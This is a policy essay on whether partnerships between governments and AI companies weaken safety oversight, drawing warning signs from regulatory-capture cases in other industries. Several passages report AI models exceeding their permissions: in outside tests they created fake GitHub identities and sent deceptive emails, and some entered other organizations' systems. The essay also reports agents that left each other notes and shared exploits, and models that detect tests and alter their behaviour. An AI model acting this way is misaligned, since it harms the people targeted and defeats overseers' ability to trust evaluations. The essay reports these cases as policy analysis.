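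In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the large general-purpose models that companies like Mistral build. They wanted codes of conduct instead. France had a stake in Mistral to protect, but Germany and Italy had none. All three governments wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, which would explain their position without France's stake.

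The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models but exempts providers of freely available models from some of them. France could not decide alone, so its ties to Mistral had less effect than they might have had under a national law. No published study has compared the safety of Mistral's models before and after the French state became a customer.

### What anyone has measured

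Government testing has found hazards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute stressed that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and should not be counted as separate incidents. It had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, so the tests are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this. The institute published the results even though they embarrassed both the companies and itself.

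The US government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 only weeks before. Its reviewers either missed this behavior or judged that the safeguards in the public version would prevent it, and the government has not said which.

The companies' disclosures suggest that reviews before release can start too late. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and later shared partial exploits. All of this happened during company testing, before a 30-day review of a launch-ready model would have begun. The accord's first layer of controls covers training, so it could matter more than the reviews if the companies carry it out.

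No one appears to have measured whether government review reduces the harm that AI models cause. Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones would be difficult because the leading American labs have all joined the testing and the accord. Open-weight models are outside the framework, but they differ from closed ones in capability and in who can alter them. Comparing incidents before and after August 2026 would not work well either, because the models are changing quickly.

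The harm from the delays is also unknown. Anthropic had been offering an earlier Mythos model to organizations that protect critical software, and its best models were unavailable for most of June. Defenders may therefore have taken longer to repair some flaws, but attackers also went without the models.

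## Warning signs that a partnership is weakening AI safety oversight

Nobody can yet measure whether AI products have become more dangerous since these deals, so the first evidence of weaker oversight will have to come from how officials and companies behave. The cases from other industries suggest eight warning signs.

| Sign | What to measure | Where the data would come from | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|
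| **Tied revenue:** public money rises with the firm's sales or value | What the treasury loses when sales or the share price fall 1 percent | Contracts, company filings, budget forecasts | Tobacco settlement |
| **Dealmakers as regulators:** the officials who negotiate the deal also decide safety questions | How many people have a hand in both | Organization charts, official calendars, signed documents | China's coal mines under provincial control |
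| **Eased reviews:** officials relax reviews in return for concessions unrelated to safety | Length of reviews for companies with and without deals, and days between concession and favor | Approval dates, announcements, internal records | FDA vouchers |
| **Waived penalties:** officials drop penalties because they need the supplier | Waivers for sole suppliers, compared with suppliers the agency can replace | Waiver notices, lists of barred contractors, court filings | Boeing's rocket units |
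| **Sidelined reviewers:** leaders bypass career reviewers or keep the criteria secret | How often leaders overrule written staff advice, and whether they published criteria before the first decision | Memos, inspectors general, resignations | FDA vouchers |
| **Official defense:** the government defends the firm against other regulators or courts | Briefs, lawsuits and trade threats on the firm's behalf | Court dockets, executive orders | Philip Morris's appeal bond |
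| **Softened commitments:** safety promises or rules weaken near the date of a deal | Changes of wording before and after the deal | Archived policies, drafts of rules | British American Tobacco in Uzbekistan |
| **Missing violations:** recorded violations fall but incidents do not | Violations per inspection, and incidents per unit of use | Inspection records, and incident reports from people outside the firm | Chinese companies that hired former officials |

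Several of these measures are misleading without a comparison. If a company rewrites its safety policy about once a year, at random times, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one rewrite falls within three months of a given deal. A single softened policy near a deal is therefore weak evidence that the partnership weakened oversight. The evidence is stronger if the company softened several rules at once, or if similar companies without deals softened none.

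Violation counts are useful only when compared with the number of inspections. If inspectors find 40 violations in 200 visits one year and 20 in 100 visits the next, the violation rate has not changed, but the inspectors are making half as many visits. If they instead find 20 violations in 200 visits the second year while injuries stay level, either the inspectors have become more lenient or the rules miss what is hurting people.

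The Air Force's treatment of Boeing's rocket units is a good model for measuring waivers. The Air Force enforced the suspension in some cases and waived it in others for the same company and the same offense, so the difference probably came from the need for supply.

### Testing the signs on past cases

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often where safety suffered than where it held.

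| Case | Signs that appeared | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese coal mines under provincial control | Tied revenue, dealmakers as regulators | Worse: more deaths per ton |
| Chinese companies with former officials | Missing violations | Worse: two to three times the death rate |
| China's tobacco monopoly | Tied revenue, dealmakers as regulators | Worse: cigarette consumption rose |
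| British American Tobacco in Uzbekistan | Tied revenue, sidelined reviewers, softened commitments | Worse rules, unclear effect on smoking |
| EU agreements on smuggled cigarettes | Missing violations | No better: the illicit market did not shrink |
| Meta since January 2025 | Softened commitments, official defense | Worse, by an uncertain amount |
| Military earplugs | None | Worse: hearing loss among veterans |
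| Boeing | Waived penalties, softened commitments | Mixed |
| General Motors under government ownership | Tied revenue | Unclear: regulators had missed the defect before the rescue too |
| FDA vouchers | Eased reviews, sidelined reviewers | Too early to judge |
| American states after the 1998 tobacco settlement | Tied revenue, official defense | Better: smoking fell |
| Thailand's cigarette company | Tied revenue | Better: smoking fell |
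| Japan Tobacco | Tied revenue, dealmakers as regulators | Better: smoking fell despite weak rules |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Waived penalties (immunity from lawsuits) | Held: the FDA kept its follow-up rule |
| Federal airbag order | None | Better: airbags spread |

Tied revenue is the least useful warning sign in the table. It appears in three of the seven cases where safety suffered and three of the five where it held or improved, so on its own it is almost no evidence of harm. But the table does not show whether safety would have improved more without it. Smoking was falling in many countries, for example, and it might have fallen faster in Japan or the United States if their governments had needed tobacco revenue less.

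Waived penalties and official defense of a company were also sometimes false alarms. The vaccine makers were protected from nearly all lawsuits, but the FDA still made them wait for safety data. Thirty-seven attorneys general sided with Philip Morris over its appeal bond, but the states kept raising cigarette taxes.

Softened commitments, sidelined reviewers and missing violations appear in no case where safety held. This makes them look more reliable than they are, because the signs were drawn from these same cases and each was bound to match at least one. The false alarms and misses are more informative than the matches, and a fair test would need cases that weren't used to draw up the list.

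It is hard to find agencies that collected money from an industry, inspected its safety, and did not have a disaster, because nobody keeps a list of them. People remember that one agency both collected oil royalties and inspected the Deepwater Horizon rig, because the rig exploded.

None of the signs would have revealed the problem with the military earplugs. The Pentagon could have bought others, and nobody rewrote a rule or waived a penalty to keep the supply coming. The maker had the poor test results, and only independent testing would have revealed them. The airbag order would not have set off a false alarm. The government was both Ford's customer and its regulator, but the list does not count buying from a company as a warning sign.

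The strongest objection to a list like this is that useful cooperation can look just like capture. The vaccine program supports this objection because it looked alarming from outside, yet the FDA held to its standard against the White House's wishes.

One warning sign is a partnership that goes years without the regulator making a decision that costs the company money or angers the officials behind the deal. The FAA made such a decision when it capped Boeing's production, as did Thailand when it adopted rules that hurt its own cigarette company. The sign is not conclusive, because a regulator might also have no reason to make such a decision if the company behaved perfectly.

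### The signs in AI in December 2026

| Sign | Status in the United States | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied revenue | Partly present | A government stake in an AI lab, or an end to the payments from chip sales |
| Dealmakers as regulators | Present | Moving reviews to an agency that neither buys AI nor bargains with its makers |
| Eased reviews | Unknown | Publication of the terms on which officials lifted the June export controls |
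| Waived penalties | Absent | An agency dropping a penalty because it needs the company's model |
| Sidelined reviewers | Present, as secret criteria | Publication of the review framework |
| Official defense | Present, for the industry as a whole | A federal law with penalties to replace the state laws under challenge |
| Softened commitments | Partly present | Companies restoring their limits on military use, or dropping the rest |
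| Missing violations | Unknown | Several years of inspection and incident records |

**Tied revenue.** The government owns about a tenth of Intel and has a claim on 15 percent of some chip sales to China, but it has no announced stake in any of the leading American AI labs. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Anthropic was staying out. If the government took the 5 percent stake that OpenAI has proposed, this sign would be fully present.

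One warning sign is that the officials who make deals with AI companies also oversee them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly heard OpenAI's pitch for a stake, and his department tests its models. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, helps run the task force that follows up on Anthropic's safety commitments. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the government reviews, and the agency is part of the Pentagon, a major customer. The companies' audits have a similar conflict of interest, because each company will choose and pay the auditor who judges its controls.

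**Eased reviews.** Trump put off signing an earlier version of the June order on AI because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). The version he signed cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes. The order also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models (NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The order did ease reviews, but no one has reported what, if anything, the companies gave in return, and Trump's stated worry about competition would explain the change without a trade. The lifting of export controls on Anthropic's models four weeks later is a better place to look for a trade, because the government has not published what persuaded it to lift them.

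**Waived penalties.** The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though it depended on Claude more than on any other AI tool. It can be firm with any one supplier because eight companies (seven in an earlier press list) agreed in May to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But Washington has few penalties to waive, because the review framework is voluntary and the September accord has no sanctions. The absence of waived penalties is therefore weak evidence of firmness.

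**Sidelined reviewers.** TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear when, or whether, the White House would release details of the review process. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Commerce Department announced in May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing, but the details later disappeared from its website, as Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters. Officials have good reason to hide test questions about hacking, but that reason doesn't cover the names of the companies that agreed to testing, which the department had already made public. No one has reported that leaders overruled the technical staff who test the models, so only half of this sign is present.

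**Official defense.** In January 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. The order behind it followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025)). However, the task force protects the whole industry rather than one favored firm, and the same administration fought Anthropic in two courts. This sign was also a false alarm in the tobacco case, but the attorneys general in 2003 wanted a smaller bond and left the tobacco rules alone, while the task force is challenging the safety rules themselves.

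One warning sign is that a company softens its commitments. Anthropic is a clear case. It gave up most of its limits on military use under government pressure, while negotiating with the Pentagon, which had demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". OpenAI loosened its limits 17 months before its 2025 agreement, and Google did so five months before its own, which is too early to tie either change to those deals. In September the companies added new, voluntary commitments by signing the White House accord.

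**Missing violations.** It is a warning sign when inspections find no violations despite incidents. People outside the companies and the government can't check for this yet, because there is no public record of inspections to compare with the incidents.

The warning signs present fit a government that keeps its reasons private and gives the same few people power to help and to punish companies. Companies dealing with such a government have reason to offer concessions, whether or not anyone asks for them. These results do not fit the idea that AI companies have simply captured Washington. In June officials restricted Anthropic's best models and delayed OpenAI's, and both decisions were costly to companies that sold to the government.

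### Incidents and outside tests as measures of safety

Incident counts would be the most direct measure of whether AI products are getting safer. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, and the state must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. New York's reporting rule takes effect on January 1. These counts will be of little use until someone divides them by how much people use the products. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while use triples, the rate per use has halved.

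Small incident counts will also mislead. If the true rate is 20 incidents a year, chance alone would put the count between about 12 and 29 in 95 percent of years, so a drop to 15 after a new policy would be little evidence that the policy worked. A low count is also a poor guide to the risk of the rare catastrophes that worry safety researchers most, just as decades without a meltdown would not show that a reactor was safe.

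Companies file these reports themselves, and one that monitors its models less closely will find fewer incidents to report. The system for medical devices is better because the FDA takes reports of injuries and malfunctions from hospitals and patients as well as manufacturers, and publishes them in a searchable database. By early 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology.

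*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the FDA's device rules. An arrangement is accountable if outsiders can see what a company does, a competent body can make the company explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA rules strong on all three criteria and calls the leading AI labs' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six. These ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the criteria are useful for assessing the White House accord. The accord's auditors may satisfy the first, but the task force has not said how it will handle the other two.

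Unlike incident counts, outside tests can find a hazard before it hurts anyone. In July, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by two leading models in its hacking tests. To track safety over time, a tester would have to run the same tests on each new release, choose them without the company's help and publish every result.

Recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, so a model's score could improve because it has become safer or because it has become better at detecting tests. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Comparing scores with incidents would help. If scores improve for two years but incidents per use do not fall, outsiders should distrust the tests.

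### Earlier studies of capture in AI

Researchers have mostly studied the tactics that AI companies use on governments. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It also warns that hasty regulation may expose the public to capture.

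For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In the paper, industry influence counts as capture only if it produces an outcome that harms the public interest, so lobbying for a good rule does not qualify. Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most feared that capture would bring weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules that shut out small competitors.

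Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. They also struggled to agree on what the public interest required, and named 14 goals for regulation. That was nearly three years ago, and the study is now mainly useful as a baseline. It has two gaps that matter today. The experts said much less about enforcement than about the content of policy, although most of the eight signs concern enforcement. Wei and colleagues also left out private threats because they considered them less relevant to the United States. The most visible threats of 2026 came from the government, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to change its terms.

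In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count 27 tactics, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers shared articles on the subject. The other 75 came from a search covering three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which returned more than 24,000 results. The team kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by title and drew a sample.

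The study recorded 249 instances of the tactics. Besides efforts to shape public debate, the most common involved ignoring laws or stretching their meaning. About half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts depend heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but 3 percent of the Reuters sample. Two people read each article separately. At first they picked exactly the same tactics for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then settled their differences by discussion. The categories are also broad. A company that breaks copyright law has done something wrong but has not necessarily influenced a regulator.

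Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their data cannot support this because they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list of tactics is still a useful guide to what reporters should look for. It includes officials who own shares in the companies they oversee, but not governments that own shares or agencies that cannot do without a supplier.

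A third study points the other way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. If companies were using their expertise to overwhelm regulators, we would expect their comments to contain the most evidence.

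Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators, and they add that a rule can match what a company wanted without the company having caused it. But public comments are only one channel of influence, and the easiest to see. The review framework of August 2026 came out of meetings whose results the White House has not published, so a company that wanted something had little need to write a public comment.

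### Which safeguards would carry over

Some safeguards would transfer to AI with little change. Thailand kept its state cigarette company off the committee that sets tobacco policy, and Congress could keep the Pentagon, as a customer, from deciding which models need review. The FDA published its vaccine standard before it saw the trial results, and the White House could publish its framework before the next review. The accord's auditors could report to a public agency as well as to the companies' boards, as Meta's auditor will report to the attorneys general.

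China's "no safety, no promotion" rules would work poorly for AI. They relied on death counts, which officials manipulated even though deaths are hard to hide. AI has no comparable agreed measure, so officials would find it easier to improve the reported number than to improve safety.

Procurement standards would let the government use its position as a customer to require safety measures. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' checks as ways to make safety profitable, though it does not claim that markets alone can protect the public. A federal contract could require the company to let outsiders test the model and to report incidents to an agency. The government could also pay only after the model passes the tests, much as it agreed to pay Pfizer only for vaccines that the FDA authorized.

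Government purchasing gives limited leverage over AI companies. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were worth at most $200 million each, while OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, or $1.1 billion a month. If postponing a new model by one month cost OpenAI a fifth of that month's revenue, it would lose more than its Pentagon agreement could pay. A purchasing standard could therefore secure inexpensive measures, such as incident reports and access for testers, but probably not a long launch delay.

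The airbag order worked partly because Ford could sell the same car to everyone. An AI company can sell the government one version of a model and the public another, so a procurement standard would protect the public only if the contract covered the public version too. Procurement standards can also lower safety. The clause that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered into every AI contract requires suppliers to remove limits.

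How officials write a standard could affect who pays when something goes wrong. An AI supplier to the military might claim the *Boyle* defense. A trial court rejected 3M's use of that defense for its earplugs because the Army had bought a finished product. If a standard sets the test results a model must achieve but leaves the design to the company, the defense would be harder to claim, and people harmed by the model would have a better chance in court.
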